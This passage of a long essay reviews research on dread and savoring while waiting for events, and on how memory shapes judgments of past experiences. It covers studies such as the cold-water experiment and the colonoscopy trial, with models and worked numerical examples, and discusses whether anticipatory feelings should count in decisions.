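Sun and colleagues use "outgrowth" for the combination of bad feelings and being unable to stop thinking about the event. The constant thinking can do harm even to someone who isn't frightened. A student who can't start on anything else for the three days before an exam loses that time, and a measure of fear alone would miss the loss. But people gave these reasons after choosing, and a reason that sounds sensible may not be why they chose as they did.

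Sun and colleagues then followed people through a real wait. Thirty-one postgraduates had to give a ten-minute presentation that counted for 80 percent of a course grade. At 9:30 every evening for the 14 days before it, they received a text message asking them to rate six feelings on a nine-point scale. They rated the same feelings once more an hour before the presentations began. Anxiety, worry, stress and fear gradually rose over the two weeks, and happiness fell. Anger hardly changed, which suggests that the students weren't just becoming more negative about everything.

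The students' dread of a presentation is much closer to ordinary dread than what people feel during a few seconds in a scanner, and it shows the same increase toward the end of the wait. But the study had no comparison group without a presentation, and the wait coincided with the end of the semester, when students may have had other worries. The nightly message may also have reminded them of the presentation on evenings when they would otherwise have forgotten it.

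### Looking forward to something good

Iigaya, Story and colleagues (2016), in *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice*, studied savoring by testing whether people wanted advance news of a reward. Fourteen heterosexual men had a 50 percent chance of seeing an erotic picture after 2.5, 7.5, 20 or 40 seconds. On each trial they could find out immediately whether the picture was coming or wait without knowing. The news couldn't change the outcome. The men were indifferent to it when the wait was short but preferred to have it when the wait was 20 or 40 seconds. A second experiment with 31 people, in which the length of the wait varied randomly from trial to trial, gave the same result.

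Ordinary savoring doesn't explain this. Suppose a man who knows the picture is coming gets 4 units of pleasure from the wait, and a man with a 50 percent chance gets 2. Early news brings 4 units half the time and none the other half, so it also averages 2. Iigaya and colleagues propose that good news is exciting because it is better than expected. In their model, the weight of anticipation is

$$\eta=\eta_0+c\,|\delta|$$

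where *η*₀ (eta) is its usual weight, *δ* now stands for the prediction error and *c* is how strongly a surprise increases anticipation. If the picture is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0, a man with a 50 percent chance expects 0.5, so good news has a prediction error of 0.5. With *η*₀ and *c* both equal to 1, the weight rises from 1 to 1.5 and the 4 units of pleasure become 6. Early news is then worth 3 units on average, against 2 for not knowing.

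Bad news should be unpleasant for the same reason. The model fit best when missing the picture was about as bad as seeing it was good, and when dread of missing it was concentrated in the last two or three seconds of the wait while savoring was spread over roughly the last 12. Dread and savoring would then nearly cancel out in a short wait, but savoring would outweigh dread in a longer one.

*The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* describes another explanation, in which people value information for itself. The brain responses it reports are consistent with both explanations. Iigaya and colleagues argue that the amount of information is the same however long the wait, so valuing information for itself can't explain why longer waits made people want the news more. But people might want news more when they would otherwise spend longer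 not knowing.

A control experiment favors this possibility. In it, 11 men went straight from many trials with a 2.5-second wait to trials with a 40-second wait. The long wait affected their choices more than it had when the waits lengthened gradually, and they described it as particularly unpleasant. They may have wanted the news to relieve the wait rather than to make it more enjoyable. But in informal conversations after the experiment, participants said that waiting was pleasant after good news and unpleasant after bad news. These reports are the study's only direct evidence of feeling, and all the participants were men waiting less than a minute for a picture.

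A later paper, *The value of what's to come*, uses the same model and explains that "savoring" in the model is a mathematically defined economic term. It may be related to savoring in psychology, which means deliberately making a good feeling stronger, but it isn't the same thing. A high value for savoring in the model therefore doesn't show that anyone felt pleasure while thinking about the reward.

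The most relevant research on longer waits concerns purchases. *Waiting for Merlot* (Kumar, Killingsworth and Gilovich, 2014) used questionnaires about planned purchases, a large study that sampled people's feelings in daily life, and news stories about people waiting in line. It found that waiting for an experience tended to be more pleasant and exciting than waiting for a possession. This is evidence that people feel savoring outside the laboratory, and it suggests that a holiday is better to look forward to than a new phone. It doesn't show that anyone would be better off waiting longer, because it compares waiting for different things and doesn't compare waiting for something with having it now.

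Citing a 2004 study by Nowlis, Mandel and McCabe, Dawson and Johnson (2026) write in *Asymmetric Anticipatory Emotions and Economic Preferences* that looking forward to a pleasure mixes enjoyment with impatience, while awaiting something bad is simply unpleasant. They add that most people want to learn the result of a lottery sooner when the prize is larger. A minority prefer to find out later, mainly those who are optimistic about winning and enjoy the thrill. A single rating from unpleasant to pleasant would hide the mixture of enjoyment and impatience, since someone who feels both might choose the middle of the scale.

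### The asymmetry between dread and savoring

If impatience cancels some of the pleasure of waiting, dread should affect people more than savoring does. Hardisty and Weber (2020), in *Impatience and Savoring vs. Dread*, found substantial dread in laboratory studies but little evidence of savoring. Tannira and Bettencourt's explanation of why people discount gains faster than losses requires this asymmetry, and Hardisty and Weber give the same explanation.

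Dawson and Johnson give two reasons for it. One is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, which makes a future loss a bigger thing to think about. The other is dread aversion, their term for dread being a stronger emotion than savoring even when the two events matter equally. Leaving out changes in attention over time, their model says that each moment of waiting for a gain or a loss of size *x* adds

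$$\text{savoring}=\alpha\,v(x),\qquad \text{dread}=-\alpha\,\lambda\,\sigma\,v(x)$$

where *v* is the value of the gain and *α* is vividness, as in Loewenstein's model. Loss aversion is *λ* (lambda) and dread aversion is *σ* (sigma). Both are 1 for someone who feels gains and losses equally.

Dawson and Johnson illustrate the model with a coin toss that wins or loses 100 dollars. The person in their example has no loss aversion, doesn't discount the future and has a *σ* of 2. An immediate toss is worth nothing to this person because the possible gain and loss cancel out. If they have to wait three periods for the result and *α* is 0.05, they get 7.5 units of savoring and 15 of dread. The toss is now worth −7.5, so they would pay 7.50 dollars to avoid it. They would value it the same as an immediate toss that wins 85 dollars or loses 100. Dread aversion therefore makes people avoid risks and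 want results sooner.

Dawson and Johnson measured these feelings with the British Household Panel Survey, which interviewed the same people every year. Their data cover 13,969 people and 125,026 interviews, about nine per person. Interviewers asked whether people expected to be better off, worse off or about the same financially in a year, and whether they were better or worse off than a year earlier. They also asked 12 questions about psychological distress, such as whether people had lost sleep over worry. Dawson and Johnson turned those 12 answers into a well-being score from 0 to 36.

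They then compared each person's scores across years. The table shows how much higher or lower the score was, on average, than in years when the person expected or reported no change.

| Financial change | Better off | Worse off | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected over the next year | +0.09 | −0.58 | 6.2 |
| Reported over the past year | +0.52 | −1.06 | 2.1 |

Expecting to be worse off affected well-being about six times as much as expecting to be better off. Loss aversion of about 2 would explain only part of this, so Dawson and Johnson estimate that *σ* is about 3. They also found that people more sensitive to expected losses tended to be more sensitive to expected gains (correlation 0.43), which fits the idea that some people imagine the future more vividly in general.

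Dread clearly has a larger effect than savoring, but how much larger is uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for savoring runs from 0.026 to 0.163, so with dread at 0.58, the ratio could be anywhere from under 4 to over 20, and *σ* would vary with it. The effects are also small. Expecting to be worse off lowers well-being by about half a point out of 36.

Questions about distress may pick up dread more easily than savoring. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same questions did detect the pleasure of having become better off. A bigger problem is that a person who is already unhappy may be pessimistic about money too. Comparing each person's answers over time removes lasting differences, such as a gloomy temperament, but not the effect of a bad month on both answers. Someone who expects to be worse off may also have had a bad year at work, which would lower their mood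 directly. Dawson and Johnson controlled for people's circumstances in the current and following years. This helps, but no set of controls would cover everything a person knows about their own prospects.

Dawson and Johnson then tested their model's prediction that people with a larger asymmetry are more cautious and impatient. These people later described themselves as less willing to take risks and less able to delay gratification. People whose asymmetry was one standard deviation larger scored, on average, 0.13 points lower on a ten-point risk scale (6,839 people) and 1.03 points lower on a hundred-point patience scale (4,173 people). Controlling for loss aversion reduced these differences to 0.09 and 0.79, but both remained statistically significant.

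When Dawson and Johnson also controlled for personality, the link with risk was no longer significant, mainly because of neuroticism, a tendency toward anxiety and other negative emotions. They see dread as one way neuroticism makes people cautious, but neuroticism could also cause both the dread and the caution. The link with patience survived, at about 0.5 points. It may be weak evidence about when people want events to happen, though, because the patience scale consisted of statements about matters such as healthy eating and spending money wisely. Someone who scores as patient on that scale because they stick to a diet may still want the first available dental appointment.

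Dawson and Johnson say that their results are correlational. They measured the feelings in earlier years than the preferences, which makes it less likely that the preferences caused the feelings but doesn't rule out a common cause. A vague expectation about next year's finances is also quite different from waiting for a scheduled event.

Their results also suggest that people feel worse when they expect to lose money, yet Harris found that people generally don't hurry to get such losses over with. Loewenstein's model allows for both findings, because in it people don't rush into lasting harms, and losing money can have lasting effects. So people can feel dread that doesn't show in their choices, and they can also prefer to have pain sooner without feeling much dread.

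### Do people forecast the wait correctly?

Sun and colleagues conclude that people accurately forecast how waiting will feel, because students waiting to give a presentation felt the same kinds of emotion that others had given as reasons for choosing an early operation or exam. They therefore argue that wanting an early date is not a bias, at least in this respect.

That doesn't follow, because the students who rated their feelings never made a forecast, and the students who made forecasts were imagining different events. The ratings show that anxiety increased, but the accuracy of a forecast also depends on how much anxiety it predicts, and the ratings don't show whether these students would have predicted more or less than they felt.

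Another study by Sun and colleagues suggests that these forecasts are not very stable. They asked 256 students to imagine an electric shock and mark on a line how much physical and mental pain they expected in total. One group expected an average of 6.0 from an immediate shock and 8.6 from one a week away. The other group expected an average of 6.5 from a shock a week away and 7.7 from one two weeks away. The same shock, a week away, was therefore rated 8.6 in one group and 6.5 in the other. Sun and colleagues write that most students expected the sooner shock to hurt more, which contradicts these averages and is probably a slip.

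There is better evidence on how well people forecast their feelings about an event than about the wait beforehand. Sun and colleagues cite studies in which people expected meaningful events to be more enjoyable than they were, and expected a spring break to be more intense, in both good and bad ways, than it was. Dawson and Johnson cite research by Kermer and colleagues, who found that people expect losses to hurt much more than gains please, but the actual difference is smaller. Dawson and Johnson suggest that people may be including the dread they expect to feel before the loss. They think dread aversion is probably at least partly justified, and not just a misprediction, because Berns and colleagues found signs of dread in the brain.

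People could overestimate or underestimate how much dread they will feel during a wait. Someone asked to imagine the three weeks before an operation will probably picture being afraid and leave out the hours of working, cooking and watching television, which would make the forecast too high. But people may also expect to put the operation out of their minds and then find they can't. Dawson and Johnson point out that predicting the feeling requires predicting how often one will think about the event. In earlier work with Demircioglu, they found that some people believe paying attention to an uncertain outcome always makes them feel worse, while others believe it helps optimists and harms pessimists.

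Repeated experience may not correct these errors. After the event, people usually remember how it went and have little reason to compare how the wait felt with how they expected it to feel. The mistaken forecasts of contrast between jellybeans persisted for a similar reason.

### A diary of the wait

The most direct test would compare people's predictions of how they will feel during a wait with their reports as it passes. Researchers could recruit people who have a real dental treatment, presentation or holiday coming up. As soon as they knew the date, participants would predict their mood on particular days of the wait and how often they would think about the event. They would also say how much they would pay to bring it forward or postpone it. Their phones would then prompt them at random times each day to report on the wait.

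Each diary prompt should first ask how people feel, then what they are thinking about, and only then mention the event. Mentioning it earlier would create some of the dread or savoring the diary is meant to measure. Frequent prompts could also change how people feel, so some participants should receive only a few, for comparison. Participants should rate excitement, impatience, fear and distraction separately.

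The diary should start on the day people learn the date, because one that covered only the last week could miss an early peak in anticipation. Dawson and Johnson cite *Temporal Profiles of Instant Utility During Anticipation, Event, and Recall* (Baucells and Bellezza, 2017), a study of feelings before, during and after an event, for the possibility that anticipation is strongest just after a decision and again just before the outcome.

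If *m*ₜ is a person's average mood on day *t* and *m*₀ is what their mood would have been without the event, the total effect of a wait of *n* days is

$$W=\sum_{t=1}^{n}(m_t-m_0)$$

Researchers can calculate the same sum from the predictions, and the difference between the two is the forecast error. Nobody can observe *m*₀ directly, so the best solution is to assign dates at random, so that some people are still waiting for the event on days when others have already had it. Where that isn't possible, similar people with nothing scheduled would provide a rougher comparison.

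Suppose, for example, that a patient predicts that each day of waiting for an operation will lower their mood by 2 points. The diary shows that it falls by only half a point a day until the last three days, when it falls by 3. If the dread on any day depends only on how many days are left, the totals for different waits are:

| Wait | Predicted loss of mood | Reported loss of mood |
|---|---|---|
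| 21 days | 42 | 18 |
| 7 days | 14 | 11 |
| 3 days | 6 | 9 |
| 1 day | 2 | 3 |

This patient would pay too much to have the operation in one week instead of three, because they expect to avoid 28 points of dread but would avoid only 7. But they would pay too little to have it tomorrow instead of in three days, because they expect to avoid 4 points and would avoid 6. The patient is wrong about both how much dread there will be and when it will come, so reducing every forecast by the same percentage wouldn't correct the error.

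The studies above each provide part of this information. Sun and colleagues have daily ratings but no forecasts, and Story and colleagues have choices about pain but no ratings of the wait. Dawson and Johnson have yearly measures of expectations and well-being, but no forecasts of how the year would feel. There is even less of this evidence for savoring, since Iigaya and colleagues studied waits of seconds, and the research on purchases compared kinds of waiting instead of testing forecasts. A diary study of people waiting for holidays, with forecasts made on the day they booked, would be especially useful.

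Very long waits would be harder to study. The students who priced an electric shock ten years away can't have known how a decade of dread would feel, and few researchers could follow them long enough to find out. A diary could at least record how often people think about the event in the first few months. If they hardly ever do, most of the dread they were willing to pay to avoid must come much later or not at all.

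## Memory as a source of utility and as a faulty record

Suppose two people plan a week's holiday and both save the best hotel for the last night. The first will enjoy remembering that hotel for years, so the good ending provides memory utility. The second will judge the whole week by its last night and book the same trip again, although most of the week was dull. For this person, the good ending creates a misleading record of the week and probably leads to a disappointing holiday next year. The two bookings look alike, and memory explains both.

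### Memories that please and memories that hurt

In their 1992 chapter *Utility from Memory and Anticipation*, the philosopher Jon Elster and George Loewenstein described two ways in which a past event can affect how someone feels now. A person can relive the event, feeling pleasure if it was good or pain if it was bad. A person can also compare it with the present, which has the opposite effect. Remembering a wonderful year abroad may make life at home seem dull, and remembering a miserable job may make the current one seem pleasant.

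In *Endowment and Contrast Effects in Judgements of Well-being*, Tversky and Griffin use "endowment effect" for the happiness or unhappiness that a memory brings directly, and "contrast effect" for its influence on how people judge later events. They argue that an event's impact on well-being depends on the balance of the two.

Suppose someone gets 3 units of pleasure a month from remembering one superb dinner and eats four ordinary restaurant meals a month. If comparison with that dinner takes half a unit of pleasure from each meal, the memory's net value is 3 − 2, or 1 unit a month. If it takes a whole unit from each, the net value is 3 − 4, or −1. Whether the memory is a net gain depends partly on how often everyday experiences prompt the comparison. If dinners produce as little contrast as the jellybeans did, the memory probably adds more pleasure than it takes away.

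People have a reason to schedule a good event early if they will enjoy remembering it, but late if the memory will make later experiences less enjoyable by comparison. The second case is a reason to prefer an improving sequence.

Zauberman, Ratner and Kim (2008), in *Memories as Assets*, use the term strategic memory protection for the steps some people take to preserve their memories. A couple may avoid the restaurant where they got engaged because an ordinary evening there could spoil the memory, or they may keep the menu as a reminder. Giving up a good dinner to protect a memory makes little sense unless the memory is worth something. But the couple may be wrong about the danger, since a second visit could also remind them of the first.

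### Memory in household spending

Minardi and Savochkin (2019) point out that much of the discussion of memory and well-being uses concepts of utility that are not linked to choices, which is a weakness from an economist's point of view. Cosaert and Potoms (2024) provide such a link in *Intertemporal Consumption with Anticipating, Remembering, and Experiencing Selves* and test it on Spanish households' purchases.

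In their model, a consumer gets utility from looking forward to a purchase, from consuming it and from remembering it. If the consumer makes a plan at date 0 that runs until date *T*, its value is

$$V=\omega_A\sum_{t} D_A(t)\,u_A(c_t)+\omega_R\sum_{t} D_R(T-t)\,u_R(c_t)+\sum_{t}u_E(c_t)$$

Here *c*ₜ is what the consumer buys in period *t*. The functions *u*_A, *u*_R and *u*_E give the utility of anticipating, remembering and experiencing it. They can differ, since a holiday may be better to look forward to than a week's groceries. *D*_A increases with the time before the purchase and *D*_R with the time after it. The weights *ω*_A and *ω*_R (omega) show how much anticipation and memory count in the decision.

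Adding only anticipation to ordinary consumption makes spending rise over the period, because late purchases allow more savoring. Adding only memory makes spending fall. With neither, spending is smooth, and with both it can be high at the beginning and end and low in between. To deal with the endless postponement that Loewenstein found in his model, Cosaert and Potoms assume that anticipation gets more weight as the end of the plan approaches, which makes up for the shorter time left to enjoy it.

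The Spanish survey recorded each household's spending every quarter. Cosaert and Potoms used a year of its data on nondurable goods to check whether any utility functions of the required kind could explain a household's purchases at the prices it faced. The model with anticipation and experience explained about two thirds of the data. The full model, which adds memory, explained nearly all of it, but is so flexible that it could have fit almost any data. Among households that fit the anticipation model, the increase in spending was especially large for restaurants, cinema and other recreation, and long-distance travel, all of which people plausibly look forward to.

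These results are better evidence of savoring than of memory utility. A year is also too short to test memory properly, because the model excludes memories after the plan ends, while people may remember a holiday for decades. Cosaert and Potoms cite a suggestion by Gilboa and colleagues that young people spend so much on celebrations and ceremonies because these produce lasting memories. That could be part of the explanation, though people also have other reasons to marry young.

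Spending data can't distinguish savoring from painful memories either. Suppose that a household can take a holiday in any of four quarters. Each quarter of waiting adds *s* units of savoring, and each quarter afterwards adds *m* units of memory utility. In this simplified version of the model, a holiday in quarter *t* is worth

$$u+s(t-1)+m(4-t)$$

so postponing it by a quarter adds *s* − *m*. A household with *s* = 3 and *m* = 0 gains 3 units from each quarter of delay. So does a household with *s* = 1 and *m* = −2, which gets less pleasure from waiting but finds ordinary life duller after the holiday. Both will go in the last quarter. Cosaert and Potoms acknowledge in a footnote that savoring and painful memories have almost identical implications in their tests, and their main model assumes that memories are pleasant.

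### Choosing the longer pain

So far the memory has been accurate, and the only question has been how it feels. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) studied what happens when people use their memory to decide which experience to repeat. They asked 32 male students to hold one hand in painfully cold 14°C water for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, the students held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water gradually warmed to about 15°C. The last 30 seconds were still unpleasant, but for most students distinctly less so. Half the students did the long trial first.

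Throughout each trial, the students turned a dial to show their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds, average discomfort was nearly the same in the short trial (8.44) and the long one (8.34). Over the long trial's extra 30 seconds, it fell by an average of 2.65 points. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 chose the long one. In a repeat of the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 people did the same.

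The choices depended on how much the ending had improved. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, who had felt little or no relief, six chose the short trial and five chose the long one.

Kahneman and colleagues explain this with what researchers now call the peak-end rule. People judge a past episode by roughly the average of its most intense and last moments. Its length has little effect, which is called duration neglect. In an earlier study, people who judged a stranger's discomfort from ratings made every five minutes thought the series 2, 5, 8 was much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4. The longer series contains all the discomfort of the shorter one and more, but the average of its peak and end is 6 instead of 8.

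The students' later statements suggest that most of them had made a mistake. On average, they said that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall and had been less cold at its worst moment. The long trial contained the whole short trial, so it can't have caused less discomfort overall. Most of the students knew which trial had lasted longer, but they made little use of this. Their choices correlated at 0.80 with their judgments of overall discomfort and only 0.16 with those of duration.

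A student could also have chosen the long trial deliberately, accepting more pain for a better memory. Kahneman and colleagues reject this explanation because none of the students mentioned any advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile. They also doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have preferred to stay in the slowly warming water. Making that offer would be a good test, but the paper doesn't report one. A few students may have valued the gentler finish in its own right, knowing it meant more pain, but the factual errors make this unlikely for most of them.

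Kahneman and colleagues also mention a form of this error that affects anticipation. If an episode ends in disappointment, people looking back may not count the hope they enjoyed along the way. Someone who looks forward to a concert for two months and then finds it canceled may remember the whole experience as a waste, even though they enjoyed looking forward to it.

### Memories of colonoscopy

A colonoscopy is an examination of the large intestine with a flexible instrument, often to look for early signs of cancer. *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) tested whether a gentler ending would improve patients' memories of the procedure and make them more willing to return. The researchers randomly assigned 682 outpatients to an ordinary colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor let the tip of the instrument rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing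 it. Patients did not know which version they had. They rated their pain every minute, and rated the whole procedure after the sedation wore off. The researchers then used billing records to see who had another colonoscopy over a median follow-up of 5.3 years.

| | Ordinary ending | Gentler ending |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
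| Duration in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Total discomfort as remembered (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Ranked it the worst of eight unpleasant experiences | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The gentler ending improved patients' memory of the procedure by only half a point on a ten-point scale. Its effect on returning is less certain, because chance could easily produce a difference between 48 and 53 percent in a trial of this size. When Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the procedure and any abnormal findings, patients with the gentler ending had 41 percent higher odds of returning (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 96 percent). The adjustment is reasonable because fewer patients in the gentler-ending group had had a colonoscopy before or had abnormal findings, and both make people more likely to return. But a result that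 becomes significant only after adjustment is weaker evidence than a clear difference in the unadjusted percentages.

The trial's measurements don't show that patients suffered more with the modified procedure, though people often describe it as a medical version of the cold-water experiment, with patients suffering more and remembering less. Pain intensity and duration were almost uncorrelated, so multiplying their averages gives a fair estimate of total pain, about 99 point-minutes for the ordinary procedure and 97 for the modified one (a point-minute is one point of pain lasting one minute). The extra rest must have added some discomfort, but too little to stand out among procedures whose length varied so much. Patients also didn't choose between the two endings, so nobody in the trial chose more pain over less.

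### Where the peak-end rule fails

The colonoscopy ratings also raise a doubt about the peak-end rule itself. Patients' memories correlated 0.44 with their worst pain and 0.33 with their pain at the end, but 0.56 with their average pain over the whole procedure, so their memories reflected more than those two moments. Duration hardly mattered, with a correlation of 0.10.

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well*, combined the results of many studies and found a large peak-end effect in all the conditions they examined. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, give the main figures from that analysis as 174 effect sizes, a peak-end correlation of 0.58 and a duration effect close to zero. They add that the average of the whole experience predicted people's evaluations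 about as well as the peak and end did. The peak, end and average tend to rise and fall together, so a high correlation with the peak and end doesn't show that people ignored everything else.

Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, addressed this problem by testing whether the peak and end predict anything that the average does not. They asked 1,889 people in Germany and Poland how happy they felt, four or five times a day for four weeks. Afterwards, participants answered up to two questions about how happy they were. The peak is a participant's happiest single report, and the end is the last one. The table shows the weight of each predictor when the peak, end and average are used together to predict the answers.

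| Question asked afterwards | Average | Peak | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are you happy in general? | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Were you happy over the past four weeks? | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| What was your average answer? | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The average always had by far the largest weight. The peak and end both mattered for the general question, but only the end mattered for the question about the past four weeks. Neither had a statistically significant effect when people estimated their average answer. A researcher can therefore reduce the error by asking a more specific question. Scharbert and colleagues found stronger effects when they defined the peak and end as whole days or weeks. Ten of the 18 effects they tested were significant.

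Their participants also remembered being happier, more anxious and more stressed over the four weeks than they had reported at the time. The exaggeration was much larger for anxiety than for happiness. Someone looking back on the weeks before an operation might likewise recall more dread than they felt, and pay too much to shorten the next wait. But part of the difference could come from missed reports, since people may be less likely to answer their phones when they are most anxious.

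Small pleasures don't always follow the rule either. *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (2019) describes three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97. The experiments tested an earlier finding that people are less satisfied with a very desirable gift followed by a less desirable one than with the better gift alone. The effect did not appear in any age group.

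Li and colleagues discuss other limits. In one study, the influence of the peak and end faded somewhere between three and seven weeks after the event. In others, average feeling best predicted how people remembered a day, or a holiday of 2 to 16 days. Length alone probably doesn't explain this, because *Affective integration in climate change communication* cites recent evidence that peak and end effects get stronger as a sequence gets longer. Holidays and ordinary days are also more varied and less intense than holding a hand in cold water, and rarely have such a definite end.

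The fading could help explain why the colonoscopy trial had such a modest effect on whether patients returned. Patients rated the procedure on the day they had it, but many would have decided months or years later whether to return. The survey by Li and colleagues can't test this, because its 324 patients gave their ratings a median of four minutes after a consultation. Their trust in the doctor correlated 0.86 with their experience of the end of the consultation, 0.84 with the consultation in general and 0.83 with its high points. These figures are too similar to show that the ending mattered more.

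People can misjudge an episode for reasons other than poor memory of its parts. Mason, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs between remembering and online evaluation in retrospective evaluation*, showed people sequences of seven numbers and asked them either to recall the numbers or to bid for the sequence, which was worth the average of the numbers. People who knew they would only have to recall the numbers remembered 61 percent of them. Those who might have to do either task remembered 50 percent, apparently because they were also working out a value as they went along. Mason and colleagues estimate that this second group would have earned more from their bids by concentrating on remembering the numbers and working out the value afterwards.

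Numbers on a screen are very different from pain. But if people also judge a painful episode while it is happening, that judgment may persist even when they remember the details correctly. This fits the cold-water experiment, where most students knew which trial was longer. Reminding them of the duration might not have changed their minds unless they also judged the trial again.

### What could justify thirty more seconds of pain?

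The cold-water measurements make it possible to estimate how much later benefit the extra pain would need. In the long trial, average discomfort was 8.34 after 60 seconds and 8.34 − 2.65, or 5.69, after 90. If it fell steadily, the extra discomfort was

$$E=30\times\frac{8.34+5.69}{2}\approx 210\text{ point-seconds}$$

where a point-second is one point of discomfort lasting one second. This treats every point on the scale as equally bad, which is a convenient assumption and may not be true.

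Under the peak-end rule, a person would rate the pain of the short trial at 8.34 and that of the long trial at about 7.02, the average of 8.34 and 5.69. They would therefore remember the long trial as 1.32 points less painful. How much relief this brings depends on how strongly they feel the pain again when they recall it. If each second of recollection brings *g* points of relief, they must spend *E*/*g* seconds recalling the trial to break even.

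| How strongly the person relives the pain | Relief while recalling it | Time needed to break even | Number of five-second memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| As strongly as the original | 1.32 points | 2.6 minutes | 32 |
| One tenth as strongly | 0.13 points | 26 minutes | 318 |
| One hundredth as strongly | 0.013 points | 4.4 hours | 3,177 |

Few people will think back 318 times to an hour in a psychology laboratory, so memory utility almost certainly doesn't justify the long trial. The answer could be different for childbirth or a serious operation, which people may think about for the rest of their lives.

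The result could also differ if the ending brings pleasure instead of milder pain. Suppose a hiker endures the same 210 point-seconds of discomfort on a last steep climb to a view. If remembering the view gives 2 points of pleasure, 105 seconds of remembering it will offset the discomfort, so the climb may be well worth making for the memory.

A milder memory, even a mistaken one, can also reduce dread. In the experiment, students waited seven minutes (420 seconds) between trials. If a student who had just finished the long trial felt half a point less dread of the next one throughout that wait, the relief would total 210 point-seconds, exactly equal to the pain added by the better ending. This benefit depends on the person having to go through something similar again and not realizing that the memory is misleading.

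A patient who returns for another colonoscopy may have cancer detected early, which is a benefit apart from any feeling. Among patients who were otherwise unlikely to return, 43 percent came back after the gentler ending and 32 percent after the ordinary one, or about one extra return for every nine patients. Three full minutes at the final pain level of 1.7 would add 5.1 point-minutes of pain for each patient and about 46 for nine patients, roughly half the pain of one ordinary colonoscopy. If the result for this group is right, the added pain seems small compared with the benefit to a patient who needs the screening. Redelmeier and colleagues note that not everyone needs a repeat colonoscopy, and for those who don't, the extra return is just another unpleasant procedure.

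Patients might disagree about whether a better memory is worth extra pain, so it is important to ask them. Kahneman and colleagues expected few patients to agree to this trade, yet their experiment suggests that patients who had experienced both versions would usually choose the longer one. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak-End Rule*, argues that doctors who lengthen a procedure without saying why deny patients an informed decision. He adds that telling them might weaken the effect, but that nobody has tested this. He calls the increase in the rate at which patients returned significant without mentioning that it was significant only after adjustment, so the benefit he weighs is less certain than it appears.

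A small addition to the cold-water experiment would help separate memory utility from misjudgment. After both trials, researchers could show each participant their two discomfort curves on one chart, point out that the long trial repeats the short one and then adds 30 seconds, and offer the choice again. Participants who switch to the short trial had probably misjudged the long one. Researchers could ask the participants who keep the long trial what they expect to gain from it and, a few weeks later, how often they have thought about the cold water and how it felt to remember it. Whatever they expected, if they have hardly thought about it, the gentler ending has brought them little memory utility.

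## Deciding which of these preferences should count

### The case for counting dread in full

In the diary example, a three-week wait for an operation lowered the patient's mood by 18 points and a one-week wait lowered it by 11, so the earlier date would spare the patient 7 points of dread. The simplest view is that those 7 points count as much as 7 points of any other bad feeling, such as a headache, because dread hurts while it lasts. On this view, the patient should give up a day's pay for the earlier date if losing the pay would lower their mood by 5 points, but not if it would lower it by 10.

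Savoring counts in the same way. A family that enjoys two months of planning a holiday has had that enjoyment, even if rain then spoils the holiday. This view needs no special theory of time, and anyone who thinks feelings matter but excludes these has to explain why.

### Four objections

Counting a patient's dread of an operation as well as the pain does not count the operation twice, because the dread and the pain are separate experiences. If the surgeon cancels on the morning of the operation, the patient has still had three weeks of dread. Economists already assume that people care about their future utility when they make plans. In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) find it "somewhat inconsistent" to assume as well that the same people get no happiness or unhappiness from what they expect.

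In their own theory, how well off a person feels at any date depends on past, present and expected utility, and well-being is the average of those feelings over time. In the basic version, every event counts at every date. If the person's beliefs are accurate, this repetition changes no decision, because it increases the importance of every event equally. Anticipation changes decisions when people dread or savor some events much more than others of the same size.

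Double counting can still happen in measurement. Suppose a patient would pay 100 dollars to avoid an operation, 80 to avoid the pain and 20 to avoid the dread. A researcher who treats the whole 100 dollars as the cost of the pain, then adds 20 for the dread recorded in a diary, has counted the dread twice. This is a reason to measure more carefully rather than to leave dread out.

Another objection is that the feeling may rest on a false belief. A patient might dread an operation because she thinks she will be awake for it, when she will be asleep. Her dread is as unpleasant as it would be if she were right, so it counts. But the surgeon could easily remove most of it by telling her she will be asleep, which is a better remedy than an earlier date. A patient who wrongly expects to feel dread has no dread to avoid by going early.

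False hope is harder to deal with, because correcting it takes away something pleasant. Someone may spend a month looking forward to seeing a friend who has already decided not to come. If only feelings count, telling that person early may do them no good unless they could make other plans, but many people would still want to know.

It may also be better to reduce a patient's dread than to choose an earlier date because of it. For example, a talk with a nurse might take 1 point of effort and halve the dread, while the earlier date would still cost 5 points in lost pay.

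| Choice | Dread | Other costs | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait three weeks | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Wait one week | 11 | 5 | 16 |
| See the nurse and wait three weeks | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| See the nurse and wait one week | 5.5 | 6 | 11.5 |

Without the nurse's help, the patient should take the earlier date, but with it the later date is better. The objection is therefore right about the remedy in this case, but it doesn't show that dread is unimportant, since relieving dread is the only reason to see the nurse. If the talk didn't help, or the patient didn't want it, the earlier date would again be best.

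Clinicians often warn that avoiding something frightening prolongs the fear. That is a good argument against putting off the dentist for years, but it has less force against going early, because a person who goes early faces the thing they fear.

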